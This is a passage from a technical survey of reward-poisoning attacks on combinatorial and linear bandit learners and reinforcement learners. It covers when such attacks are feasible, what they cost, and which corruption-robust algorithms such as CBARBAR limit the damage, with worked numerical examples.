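In a run of ten billion rounds, the attacker can get at most nine of the 20 bundles shown. If i is equally likely to be any of the 20, the attacker finds the right one with a probability of at most 45%. Otherwise it is left with bundles that have a negative gap, and CUCB plays each of these only a limited number of times unless the attacker's budget grows in proportion to T. To keep a wrong bundle on the page, the attacker must raise its accessory's apparent sales from 0.8 to 0.9, which takes about one changed outcome every ten rounds, or a billion in all.

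Balasubramanian and colleagues let n grow and choose a horizon by which the learner can have shown at most half of the bundles. This horizon is exponential in n, so it exceeds any polynomial threshold once n is large enough. With probability close to one half or higher, the attacker has not found S_i by then and fails. So no attack can succeed with high probability across the family, although an attacker who knows i succeeds on each instance.

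This is a statement about the family of n instances, and the attacker's difficulty is that it does not know which one it faces. On any single instance, the attack that always promotes bundle i works without using the means, and an attacker could choose it by chance. The paper's wording is therefore a little loose when it describes the attackability of a specific instance as depending on what the attacker knows.

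### When a wrong guess is cheap

An unlucky first guess is not enough to create the obstacle. In version 2 of the two-route example with the extra route B, an attacker who would accept either Q (mean cost 1.2) or B (0.9) can succeed only with B, because Q's gap is negative. Suppose the attacker guesses Q and reports a cost of 1 for both A and B.

After about 220 rounds the learner has taken Q roughly 100 times and each of the other routes about 60 times. If edge costs are 0 or 1, the average cost on Q is almost three standard errors above 1 in a typical run, and the attacker can conclude that Q will not work. The attacker has changed at most about 120 outcomes, and it now stops tampering with B. The learner still takes B often, because the earlier tampering left B looking as good as A, and it observes B's true cost each time. B's average soon falls below A's false cost of 1, and the attack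 continues as if B had been the target from the start. Trying Q first adds about 6% to the roughly 2,100 changed outcomes that targeting B requires in a million rounds.

In the publisher's problem, by contrast, a spoiled bundle cannot recover through the learner's own exploration, because its optimistic value is at most 1 + ε, far below the lease's 2 − 2ε. It can recover only through the catalogue, which shows all the products at once and so also keeps adding observations of products the attacker has not tried yet.

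### How much does the theorem rule out?

An attacker who picks one of n bundles at random and sticks to it succeeds with probability 1/n. With 20 bundles this is 5%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try this on many publishers.

The attacker could remove this obstacle with outside information, by buying sales figures for the accessories or finding them in another shop's records. Watching the publisher's learner before the attack would not help, because an untampered CUCB ranks the catalogue, at about 18.9, above any bundle and never shows one.

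A different learner might reveal i to the attacker. Suppose it occasionally picks one of the 22 options at random, as ε-greedy does. After about 880 of these random rounds, it would have tried each bundle about forty times. The probability that an ordinary accessory sells in all forty tries is only 0.8^40, or about 0.01%, so the attacker would almost certainly know i. The theorem is specific to CUCB, which explores only options that look promising, so here the attacker doesn't get this information.

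In many applications, including spanning trees, ranked lists and coverage problems, the gap is never negative, so the attacker can choose any target, ties aside, and run the standard attack. Balasubramanian and colleagues state this as a corollary, with CUCB and the greedy oracle as the learner in the coverage case. An attacker who doesn't know the instance can still need a larger budget, since a target with a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1 may require about a hundred times as much.

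The conclusion that "adversarial attacks on CMAB are difficult in practice" goes further than the theorem supports. It rests on two claims: attackers seldom know the environment, and no general attack can exist for unknown instances. The second claim follows from the hard family. But the same paper reports successful attacks in unknown environments on coverage, trees, ranked lists and randomly chosen routes. It also recommends judging each application separately, which is the better-supported position. It does not settle the unknown case for routes, where the gap can have either sign, or whether real problems contain structures like the catalogue and the lease.

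### Attackers who learn while attacking

Several recent papers study attackers who adapt during the attack, but none tests a combinatorial learner with many candidate targets. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) compares adaptive and non-adaptive attackers on ordinary bandit problems. One of its learners is a transformer trained in advance to play new bandit problems. In one setting, the transformer's average regret was about 12 without an attack, 22 against a non-adaptive attacker and 60 against an adaptive one. Training it to withstand non-adaptive attackers helped little against adaptive ones, leaving its regret at about 45. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to about 22. The margins of error are wide, up to about 18 either way, because there were only ten repetitions, but robustness to non-adaptive attacks was clearly a poor guide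 to robustness to adaptive ones.

The attacker can also be a bandit learner. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) studies an attack on learners that see a description of each arm before choosing. The attacker alters the descriptions and never sees a reward. It uses the learner's choices to estimate the learner's reward predictions, and refits this model at intervals because the learner keeps changing. A bandit algorithm then balances the strength of the tampering against two ways of avoiding detection. On three datasets, the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks. But the guaranteed damage grows only in proportion to the number of attacked rounds, so the result does not establish that a small budget can control the learner for a whole run.

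The second half of *When Can You Poison Rewards?* comes closest to addressing unknown instances. It treats reinforcement learning, where the learner takes several actions per episode and each affects the situation it faces next. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy (a rule for choosing actions), but knows neither the rewards nor how actions lead from one situation to another. In the first stage, it tampers with rewards, including those of the target policy, so that the learner tries that policy and the attacker can gather data on it. In the second stage, it penalises departures from the target and gradually corrects for the false rewards it gave the target earlier.

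The bound on the total corruption has one term that grows as the first stage gets longer and another that shrinks. A first stage of about √T episodes balances them, for a total of order T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. This is much more than the logarithmic corruption that the standard attack on CUCB needs, but still a vanishing share of T. The guarantee covers one type of optimistic learner, and it assumes that the first stage succeeds in making the target look best and that the second finds penalties large enough to keep it there. If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but according to the paper, another attack might still work.

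The paper also considers attackers who would accept any of several policies. If these policies lead to different situations, the attacker has to test each one separately. An attacker who knows the environment can do this by calculation before the attack. Without that knowledge, it would have to run the tests on the learner, and the false rewards from one test could interfere with the next, as they do in the publisher's problem.

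## What if the learner sees only the total reward, or chooses actions in sequence?

The combinatorial test assumes semi-bandit feedback, where the learner sees the reward of each item it chooses. Many learners see only a total, such as a page's sales without a record of which advertisement produced them. An attacker's false reports then have to be consistent with fewer facts, so the attacker can sometimes steer a learner that it could not have steered under semi-bandit feedback.

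### Totals make a linear bandit

Suppose rewards add up. Write each super arm S as a vector x_S of m zeros and ones, with a 1 for every base arm in S. The expected total is then

r_S(μ) = x_S · μ.

A learner that sees this total plus noise faces a linear bandit whose hidden parameter is μ. This model does not cover non-additive rewards, such as the chance of a click on a ranked list.

The linear-bandit test by Wang and colleagues, which the previous section described in words, is a convex program. Let x be the target's vector, θ* the true parameter and ‖θ‖ the length of a vector (the root of the sum of its squares). The program looks for a false parameter θ̃ that makes the target best by the largest margin ε:

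- maximise ε
- subject to x · θ̃ = x · θ*,
- x · θ̃ ≥ ε + x_a · θ̃ for every other action a,
- ‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1.

The first constraint fixes the component of θ̃ along x, so the attacker can choose only the perpendicular component. According to the theorem, the instance is attackable exactly when the best margin, ε*, is positive. The attacker is action-aware, and the budget is the total size of the changes. The definition has no polynomial requirement, so any budget sublinear in T counts as small.

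If ε* > 0, the attacker reports rewards that match θ̃ whenever the learner plays a rival. It does not change the target's rewards, because they already match θ̃. The attack works against any no-regret learner for the same reason as in ordinary bandits.

If ε* < 0, no attack with a sublinear budget can make LinUCB play the target in almost every round. If one did, true rewards would far outnumber false ones, so LinUCB would estimate the target's reward correctly, and the target's confidence bonus would shrink towards zero. To keep choosing the target, LinUCB would need an estimate of θ that gave no rival a higher reward. In the limit, that estimate would satisfy the program with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts ε* < 0.

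The theorem also counts ε* = 0 as robust, but the proof does not hold in general for that case. Take a target (0, 1), rivals (1, ½) and (−1, ½), and θ* = (1, 0), all rescaled to fit the norm bounds. Keeping the target's reward at 0 forces θ̃ to have the form (α, 0), which gives the rivals rewards of α and −α, so ε* = 0. The attacker can instead report rewards that match (0, γ), which make the target worth γ and each rival γ/2. With γ = T^(−1/4), LinUCB's regret of about √T limits the total corruption to order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the effect of tampering on the target's estimate shrinks faster than the rivals' bonuses, which is false in this example.

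### The bound on rewards can decide the answer

In a route problem, removing the last constraint would make every target attackable, because every other route uses at least one edge outside the target, and the attacker could make that edge look arbitrarily bad. But in the previous section's three-arm example, no false parameter of any length works, because the two rivals lie on opposite sides of the target.

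In the two-route example, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 1) for Q. The attacker keeps Q's total cost at its true value and raises A's apparent cost as far as the bound allows. Because the routes share no edges, the type of feedback makes no difference, and the gap depends only on the bound.

| Bound on the false edge costs | Gap in version 1 | Gap in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each cost between 0 and 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
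| Length of the cost vector at most 1 | +0.02 | −0.67 |
| Length at most √3 | +0.84 | +0.31 |

The true costs satisfy all three bounds. The bound √3 is the smallest length that allows every combination of edge costs between 0 and 1, but it also allows a cost of 1.51 for route A, which has only one edge and so can cost at most 1. With that bound, the test classifies version 2 as attackable.

The learner has to enforce the bound. The proof by Wang and colleagues uses a version of LinUCB tuned to keep its estimates within the permitted length. A navigation service that accepts a reported cost of 1.51 for a one-edge trip loses the protection that version 2 offers.

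### Does seeing less help the attacker?

To isolate the effect of feedback, let each item's mean lie between 0 and 1 in both tests. Suppose a publisher has two spaces on a page and three advertisements, which lead to a sale with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. It can also lease one space at a known price of 0.5. The attacker wants the publisher to show advertisements 1 and 2.

| Option | True value | Semi-bandit attack | Total-reward attack |
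|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements 1 and 2 (target) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Advertisements 2 and 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Advertisement 2, other space leased | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Gap | | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner sees advertisement 2 selling on the target page, so the attacker cannot hide its value with a small attack budget. Under total-reward feedback, the learner sees only that the two advertisements together sell 0.8 per round, so the attacker can make it appear that advertisement 1 sells with probability 0.8 and advertisement 2 never sells. The attacker reports no sales whenever the learner tries another option, and the target appears better than the next-best option by 0.3.

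When rewards are additive and the bounds on items stay the same, showing the learner only the total reward instead of each chosen item's reward cannot lower the gap. A false parameter that keeps every target item's mean also keeps their total, so any false parameter that works under semi-bandit feedback also works under total-reward feedback.

A learner can still detect the attack from the data. Both advertisements sell in 12% of the rounds with the target page, which could not happen if advertisement 2 never sold. A learner that uses only averages ignores this evidence.

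The attack can also be harder to carry out when the learner sees only the total reward. Under semi-bandit feedback, the attacker reports 0 for every item outside the target and needs no estimates. With only totals to falsify, it has to keep them consistent with a single set of item means. If the publisher may choose any two of four advertisements, for example, no set of means gives a total of 0.8 for the target pair and 0 for every other pair. The attacker needs to know the target's value before it can choose consistent totals.

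### Estimating the target's value during the attack

In its first stage, the attack by Wang and colleagues obtains this estimate while giving the learner rewards generated from an invented parameter that makes the target best. In the second stage, it changes only the rewards of competing actions, apart from one correction.

Against LinUCB, the best length for the first stage is about √T rounds, and the total corruption is of order T^(3/4), as in the two-stage attack on reinforcement learning. Against Robust Phase Elimination, a corruption-tolerant learner, the total rises to order T^(4/5). Both orders omit logarithmic factors.

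The correction cancels the false rewards that the attack on LinUCB gave the target in the first stage. The attacker makes the whole correction in one report, when the learner first plays the target in the second stage. If the attacker overstated the target's reward by 0.5 in each of 1,000 rounds, this report has to be about 500 below the usual reward, which is impossible when rewards are clicks or star ratings. The attack on Robust Phase Elimination does not need this correction.

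In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, both learners played the target in a steadily growing number of rounds while the total corruption grew sublinearly. Robust Phase Elimination required more corruption and played the target less often than LinUCB. But Wang and colleagues drew new instances until they found attackable ones, so the experiments do not test whether attacks fail when the program predicts they will.

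### Decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also affect which states it reaches. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that if the transition probabilities are known, attacks on an episodic reinforcement learning problem reduce to attacks on a combinatorial bandit.

A base arm is a combination of step, state and action, and a super arm is a policy. The trigger probability p_i^π is the chance that policy π reaches that state at that step and takes that action. The policy's expected reward is

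r_π(μ) = Σ_i p_i^π μ_i.

This function is monotone and satisfies the smoothness condition with L = 1. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, finds the best policy exactly. The learner sees the reward at every step, so the semi-bandit test applies.

Suppose each episode has two steps. In the first, action a gives no reward and leads to a good state with probability 0.9, while action b gives a reward of 0.3 and leads there with probability 0.1. The good state gives a reward of 1, and the other state gives 0. The expected total reward is 0.9 for a and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for b, but the attacker wants the learner to choose b. The standard attack cannot reduce a's immediate reward to 0 because it is already 0, and it cannot lower the good state's reward because b also leads there. The gap is therefore 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so a still looks better than b under this attack.

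To keep the learner on b, the attacker has to make the good state's reward appear to be at most 0.375. This means removing an average of 0.625 from the reward in the 10% of episodes that reach that state, a total of 62,500 over a million episodes.

### Linear Markov decision processes

Listing every state and action is impractical when there are many of them. A linear Markov decision process instead describes each state-action pair by n features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the linear-bandit test to this setting.

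Its criterion for success is strict. The learner has to follow the target policy at every state and step that the policy can reach, in all but a vanishing share of episodes, and the attacker's total corruption has to be sublinear. The program again maximises a margin ε, now over one false reward parameter θ̃_h for each step h. Let Q̃_h(s, a) be the expected false reward from taking action a in state s at step h and following the target policy afterwards. The constraints are:

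- *The target action looks best.* In every state the target policy reaches, Q̃_h for its action exceeds Q̃_h for any other action by at least ε.
- *The target costs nothing.* In those states, the false reward for the target's action equals the true one.
- *The false parameters are bounded.* ‖θ̃_h‖ ≤ √n at every step.

The paper classifies an instance as attackable exactly when the best margin ε is positive. The proof follows the one for linear bandits, with Q-value estimates in place of reward estimates. The learner that resists attack is LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that needs no special defence. When the best margin is exactly zero, the proof sketch considers only attacks of the form in the program, which leave the target's rewards unchanged.

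The third constraint changes the answer in the two-step example. If each of the four state-action pairs has its own feature, then n = 4 and √n = 2, and the program allows a false reward of about −1.98 for action a. Action a then appears to be worth −1.08, and the margin for b is about +1.5. The combinatorial test gave a margin of −0.5 for the same problem because it kept rewards between 0 and 1.

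*When Can You Poison Rewards?* states that its proof still works with a limit Δ on the change to each reward instead of the norm bound. In the example, the margin is then Δ − 0.5, so the attacker must be able to lower a's reward by more than 0.5. The bound used in the test should therefore match what the reward log can record.

### Testing the prediction on control tasks

The experiments use three simulated control tasks: a robot that runs, a car that climbs a hill and a pendulum. The attacker wants the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. These tasks are not linear Markov decision processes, so the experimenters used a neural network to learn features that make each task approximately linear. They then solved the program on the learned features and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes. For each task they collected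 100 learned versions that the program classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust.

| Task | Vulnerable versions where the learner adopted the target behaviour | Robust versions where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Hill-climbing car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The program predicted well, but the attacker still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the versions classified as robust. The attacker's other failures are weaker evidence than the theorem, because they show only that those particular attacks did not work.

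The classification depends on the learned features. Because training is random, the same task was classified as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others, although the physics and the attacker's goal stayed the same. The paper acknowledges in its theoretical section that no guarantee may hold for the original environment. Its conclusion still claims that the program accurately predicts attack success in the original environments, which is more than these experiments support. An operator could not certify a real robot as robust by solving the program on one set of learned features.

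### What linear learners can guarantee

The bounds so far concern learners without special protection. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, design a learner that withstands an action-aware attacker with a known budget C, even if the true reward parameter changes from round to round. For K actions in m dimensions, its regret is of order

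√(mT log K) + mC,

up to logarithmic factors. The budget adds up the sizes of the changes to the observed totals. The term mC is unavoidable, for the same reason as in ordinary bandits.

As with Exp3, dividing rewards by small probabilities magnifies false reports about rarely drawn actions. Di and Gu's learner instead gives each action a number, called a radius, that limits how far a false reward can move that action's estimate. The radii never decrease, and as they grow, the algorithm adds a bonus to offset the possible damage.

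The bound assumes that expected totals lie between −1 and 1. For super arms of up to d items with rewards between 0 and 1, we have to divide rewards and budget by d and then scale the regret back up. This gives

d√(mT log K) + mC.

If the learner chooses ten of a hundred products in each of a million rounds, the first term is about 550,000, or 0.55 per round out of a possible 10. A budget of 1,000 adds 0.1 per round. These figures leave out constants and the remaining logarithmic factors.

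The regret depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, but the algorithm stores a probability for each action. Choosing ten products out of a hundred would require more than 17 trillion probabilities. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate for general action sets.

Zhao and Tan (2026) study how the arrangement of the actions affects the damage from corruption in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*. The corruption shifts the loss vector, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest resulting change in any action's loss. They measure the learner's regret on the shifted losses, so its regret on the original losses can be up to 2C larger.

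Without corruption, a linear learner can sometimes identify the best action cheaply even if the smallest suboptimality gap Δ is tiny, because other actions reveal the same information. One might hope that corruption would do little damage in those instances too. Zhao and Tan prove otherwise. They construct instances where information stays cheap however small Δ is, yet for large enough C and T, some corruption forces every learner to have regret of at least order

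min{√T, √(C/Δ)}.

If the smallest gap falls by a factor of 100, this lower bound can rise tenfold. Their algorithm almost matches this dependence on the gap, with an exponent of 129/256 compared with 1/2 in the lower bound.

On one infinite set of actions in the plane, the gap shrinks so quickly as actions approach the best one that no learner can limit regret to order log T + √C for every horizon and budget. This cannot happen for a fixed combinatorial bandit with finitely many super arms and a unique best one, because its smallest gap is always positive. That gap can still be small enough for corruption to add substantial regret.

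### Rewards with diminishing returns

Linear methods do not apply when the items' contributions overlap, as in coverage problems. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Nikolaou and Terzi, 2026) gives an efficient learner for any monotone submodular reward between 0 and 1. The learner chooses at most d of m items and sees only the total reward. Its regret against 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best fixed set's reward is of order d√(mT log(m/d)).

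The theorem does not include an attack budget, but it allows the reward function to change every round as long as the changes don't depend on the learner's choices. The 2C argument therefore covers an attacker who fixes all the false reward functions in advance, keeps them monotone and submodular with values between 0 and 1, and leaves the empty set worth 0. If C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any set's reward, this attack adds at most (2 − 1/e)C, or about 1.63C, to the regret.

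Most tampering does not meet these conditions. For example, lowering the reported value of one set can make it look worse than a smaller set inside it, which breaks monotonicity. The guarantee also doesn't cover an action-aware attacker. This algorithm, too, divides observed rewards by probabilities that can be small.

A slower method offers more protection. Nie, Aggarwal and Quinn (2024), in *Stochastic k-Submodular Bandits with Full Bandit Feedback*, study problems where the learner also assigns each chosen item one of k types, such as which of k messages to send a person. Whenever an offline algorithm needs the value of a set, their learner plays that set N₀ times and gives the algorithm the average reward. It then plays the set the algorithm returns for the rest of the run. They prove that if every average is within ε of the truth, the returned set's value is at most δε below what the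 approximation factor guarantees, where δ depends on the problem.

This tolerance is for estimation errors, and Nie and colleagues do not derive a corruption bound from it. But an attacker with total budget C, even an action-aware one, can shift an average of N₀ observations by at most C/N₀, which adds at most δCT/N₀ to the regret. For a fixed problem, their choice of N₀ grows roughly like T^(2/3), so the regret is of order T^(2/3) + C·T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is sublinear if C grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

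The constants limit the practical value of this result. With the published settings, choosing five of 100 items with a single type takes up to 500 queries, and δ = 6. Over a million rounds, the learner tries each queried set 629 times, which can take about 314,000 rounds. An attack budget of only 10 can then add almost 0.1 to the loss in each remaining round, where rewards are at most 1.

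## What can a robust combinatorial learner guarantee?

With semi-bandit feedback, a learner can keep the damage from tampering roughly proportional to the budget C, provided the attacker commits before the learner draws its super arm. Two methods achieve this for almost any family of super arms. Xu and Li's CBARBAR needs only an ordinary optimisation routine and calls it rarely. The method in *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously* (Zimmert, Luo and Wei, 2019) loses less when nobody attacks but solves a harder optimisation problem in every round. Both require that a super arm's reward be the sum of its base arms' rewards and that the learner observe the reward of every base arm it chooses. They therefore cover routes, spanning trees and fixed-size displays, but not influence campaigns or ranked lists that users stop reading partway.

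### What the budget limits

Xu and Li count the sum of the d largest changes to base-arm rewards in each round toward the attacker's budget, whether or not the learner observes them. A super arm holds at most d base arms, so the attacker cannot shift any super arm's apparent reward by more than this sum. Over the whole run, no super arm's total shift can exceed C.

The proof holds only for an action-blind attacker.

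### CBARBAR, epoch by epoch

CBARBAR adapts the single-arm learner of Gupta and colleagues and, like that learner, works in epochs of increasing length. The gap Δ_i of base arm i is the difference in reward between the best super arm and the best one that contains i. For each base arm i, CBARBAR keeps an estimate G_i of this gap, which starts at 1, and a representative super arm Z_i that contains i. It also keeps Z*, its current choice of best super arm. Epoch k runs as follows.

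1. *Allocate exploratory plays.* Each Z_i receives λd²/G_i² plays, where λ is a factor of order log(mT).
2. *Add plays of the current best.* Z* receives λd²m · 2^((k−1)/2) extra plays.
3. *Play in random order.* In each round, the learner draws one of these super arms with probability proportional to its allocation.
4. *Estimate afresh.* It estimates the mean of i only from this epoch's plays of Z_i.
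5. *Choose new super arms.* It lowers each estimate by a margin of G_i/(16d) and asks the oracle for the best super arm overall, the new Z*, and for the best one containing each i, the new Z_i.
6. *Update the gaps.* It computes the best reward with the margins added instead of subtracted. The new G_i is the difference between this reward and the lowered value of the new Z_i, but never less than 2^(−k/4) or half the old G_i.

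As in the single-arm version, the learner plays an item that looks bad less often but never drops it. The first step has a factor of d² because errors add up across a super arm. The learner must estimate each mean to within about G_i/d to compare super arms to within about G_i.

### How the steps limit the damage

Random order dilutes the tampering, as in the single-arm learner. Suppose the attacker changes the outcomes of i by a total of C_i during an epoch of N rounds. Only a share of these changes falls on plays of Z_i, and with high probability the estimate of i is wrong by at most

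2C_i/N + G_i/(16d).

The second term covers ordinary noise. The first term, summed over the items of any super arm, is at most 2C_k/N, where C_k is the budget the attacker used in epoch k. The budget counts the d largest changes so that this bound holds.

The effect of an attack fades because the learner makes fresh estimates in each epoch. In the proof, the effect of tampering on the choice of super arms halves with each epoch, while the epochs grow by a factor of only about √2. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 of its budget in an epoch of 10,000 rounds. This can raise the loss per round by at most 0.4 in the next epoch, 0.2 in the one after and 0.1 in the one after that. Those epochs last about 14,000, 20,000 and 28,000 rounds, so the maximum added loss in each epoch is about 0.71 times that in the previous one. The total is at most about 19,000 however long the run continues, and this maximum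 is a fixed multiple of the budget used.

This calculation would fail if the attacker could make the next epoch much longer. An error of C_k/N, carried into an epoch m times as long, would add regret on the order of mC_k. The lower limits on G_i prevent this. The first, 2^(−k/4), keeps the learner from playing an item a huge number of times because of a tiny early gap estimate. The second, half the old value, keeps each item's allocation from more than quadrupling from one epoch to the next.

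The extra plays of Z* make up at least half of each epoch, so the epoch length stays within a factor of two of a fixed schedule whatever the attacker does. For super arms, these plays and the first limit are enough for the proof. The halving limit matters in Xu and Li's version for ordinary bandits, which has 1/m as many extra plays. There it helps reduce Gupta and colleagues' mC term to C.

Exploration accounts for most of the remaining regret. An item with gap Δ_i receives about λd²/Δ_i² plays per epoch, each losing about Δ_i. Over m items and about log T epochs, this gives a total regret of order

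C + d²m log²T/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest positive suboptimality gap of any super arm. Xu and Li take the smallest positive gap of any base arm instead. This can be larger if super arms differ in size or several are equally good, and one step of their proof then needs the smaller value. Suppose the best super arm is {1, 2} and item 2 is almost worthless. The super arm {1} is then inferior by a tiny amount, but neither item has a positive gap.

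The published λ is 1,024 · log₂(8m log₂T/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of error, set to 1/T in the proof. When a learner chooses three of 100 items over 30 million rounds, λ is about 40,000, and the first epoch alone would take 72 million rounds. Xu and Li set λ to 12 in their experiments.

They also designed a learner for approximate oracles, but it assumes uncorrupted data. This learner discards items permanently. The proof allows this because the learner has already found a good enough super arm by the time it discards any item from the best one. Corrupted data could invalidate that argument.

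### Regularised optimisation

Zimmert and colleagues work with inclusion probabilities, where x_i is the probability that the learner's random super arm contains base arm i. The possible vectors of these probabilities form the convex hull of the super arms. In the two-route example, they are the vectors (x, 1 − x, 1 − x), where x is the probability of driving route A.

In each round, the learner chooses the x in this hull that minimises

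Σ_i x_i L_i + √t · Σ_i [ −√x_i + γ(1 − x_i) log(1 − x_i) ],

where L_i is the estimated total loss of base arm i so far and γ is a constant, usually 1. It then draws a super arm whose inclusion probabilities equal x. For each item it observes, it divides a shifted version of the loss by x_i, which makes the estimates correct on average even for items it rarely chooses.

Without the second sum, called the regulariser, the learner would always play the super arm with the lowest estimated loss. The regulariser keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. When x_i is near 0, the learner has little data on item i, and the −√x_i part ensures enough exploration. When x_i is near 1, the learner observes the item in almost every round, and the logarithmic part, which suits problems with full information, has the larger effect.

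To estimate how often an inferior item appears, suppose its loss exceeds that of the item it would replace by Δ_i per round. After t rounds, its total loss L_i is then larger by about Δ_i t. The slope of √t · √x_i equals this difference when x_i ≈ 1/(4Δ_i² t). For Δ_i = 0.1 and t = 10^6, the item appears about once in 40,000 rounds. Summing Δ_i x_i over all T rounds gives a regret of about ln T/(4Δ_i), although the proved constants are much larger.

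This also explains why tampering adds only about the attack budget, C, to the learner's regret. If the attacker shifts the totals by C in favour of an inferior item, the true difference of Δ_i per round offsets the shift after about C/Δ_i rounds. The learner loses Δ_i in each of those rounds, or about C in total.

### The self-bounding argument

The formal proof bounds the regret in terms of itself. Let S* be the best super arm, P_t the probability that the learner plays another one in round t, R the true regret, and R′ the regret measured on the tampered outcomes. The general analysis of regularised methods gives

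R′ ≤ a · Σ_t Σ_{i not in S*} √(x_{t,i}/t)

for some constant a. We leave out a part for the items in S*, which adds an amount that does not grow with T. The probabilities x_{t,i} outside S* sum to at most dP_t, so the inner sum is at most √(mdP_t/t). The bound is therefore small when the learner almost always plays S*.

Each play of another super arm loses at least Δ, so

R ≥ Δ · Σ_t P_t.

For any P_t, the product a√(mdP_t/t) is at most ΔP_t/2 + a²md/(2Δt). Summing over rounds gives

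R′ ≤ R/2 + a²md(1 + ln T)/(2Δ).

Without an attack, R′ equals R, and moving R/2 to the left side leaves a regret of order md log T/Δ. With an attack, R exceeds R′ by at most 2C, as in ordinary bandits. The same step then gives

R ≤ a²md(1 + ln T)/Δ + 4C.

The argument requires a unique best super arm. If two are tied for best, the learner can alternate between them without adding regret, so low regret no longer implies that P_t is small. CBARBAR does not need this assumption.

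Zimmert and colleagues prove the result without corruption and a regret of order √(mdT) for arbitrary outcomes. A learner with both guarantees is called best-of-both-worlds because it does not need to know which kind of data it faces. Xu and Li credit the method with the corrupted bound of order C + dm log T/Δ. Ito (2021) notes in *Hybrid Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits and Adversarial Linear Bandits* that the 2019 paper by Zimmert and colleagues does not state a corruption bound, but that a small change to its proof gives one.

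The proof for untampered data allows the average outcomes to change over time, as long as S* remains best by at least Δ in every round. In one simulation, Zimmert and colleagues had a learner choose five of ten items while the losses of all ten rose and fell together in phases of increasing length. They compare this to an attacker who periodically delays every edge of a network by the same amount. Over ten million rounds, their learner's regret stayed low, while a UCB learner and Thompson sampling had nearly linear regret. The total size of this disturbance grows in proportion to T, so a budget measured by size can greatly overstate the harm to a learner of this kind.

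### Later refinements

Some papers report a corruption term that grows only like √C. We can derive it by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the whole sum above. If B stands for a²md(1 + ln T)/Δ, this gives R′ ≤ √(BR). Since R ≤ R′ + 2C, it follows that

R′ ≤ B + √(2BC).

This bounds the regret on the tampered outcomes. The true regret can be 2C higher, so its bound still has a term linear in C. Ito's paper lists the √C form for the 2019 method in a table but later describes that form as unknown. The derivation supports the table.

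Ito proves a √C-type bound for a new learner, where C counts only the largest change to any single base arm in each round. The attacker can shift a super arm by d times the amount counted, so converting the bound to true regret can add 2dC. The learner replaces −√x_i with −log x_i, gives each base arm its own exploration rate, and predicts the next outcomes from earlier ones. When the data follow no fixed distribution, its bound improves if the best super arm has a low total loss, or if losses vary little around their averages or from one round to the next, but its worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √log T.

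Ito also shows that the problem's structure can reduce the factor dm. For matroids, which include spanning trees and fixed-size sets, it falls to about m − d. When the learner chooses three of 100 items, this reduces the factor from 300 to about 98. These smaller regret bounds do not protect spanning trees from the action-aware attacks described earlier.

*Further Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2023) gives a regret bound that depends on how much the outcomes vary. In the stochastic case, the bound is of order log T times the sum of dσ_i²/Δ_i over the items outside the best super arm, where σ_i² is the variance of item i. A product that sells 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so its term is about 25 times smaller than at maximum variance.

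Two papers from 2025 extend these methods. In *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, by Li, Aleksić and colleagues, the learner sees a description of the user before it chooses. Losses are linear in this description, and the attacker shifts their coefficients. The regret is of order log³T plus a corruption term, which the main theorem treats as a constant and omits. In *Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem*, by Nakamura, Kuroki and Chen, the learner can use a base arm several times in a round, as when a company sends several trucks down one road. The learner pools the trucks' observations rather than treating each truck as a separate base arm, which would require estimating the same road many times. The regret is of order log T on stochastic data and about √T on arbitrary data. The corruption level in this paper counts the largest change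 to any single observation in each round.

### What does the computation cost?

CBARBAR makes about m log T oracle calls in total. It needs an oracle that can also find the best super arm containing a given item, and such oracles exist for shortest paths, matroids and most other problems with efficient algorithms. The regularised methods solve a convex program in every round. This is manageable when a few constraints describe the hull, as for fixed-size sets, but Xu and Li consider it very difficult or computationally impractical for families such as spanning trees.

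For fixed-size sets, Li and colleagues reduce the program to finding one number. Another approach adds random noise to the estimated losses and gives the result to an ordinary oracle. *A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for m-Set Semi-Bandit Problem* (2026) develops this approach for fixed-size sets.

Xu and Li compared CBARBAR with the regularised method on choosing three of seven items over ten million rounds. The best three items had a mean of 0.6 and the others 0.4. The attacker swapped the means of the good and bad items, either from the start until the budget ran out, or whenever the learner had become likely to choose the good ones. The table gives the regret under whichever attack caused more.

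| Learner | Running time | C = 0 | C = 6,000 | C = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised method | 45 minutes | 800 | 10,544 | 44,982 |
| CBARBAR | 5 minutes | 9,816 | 17,046 | 43,278 |

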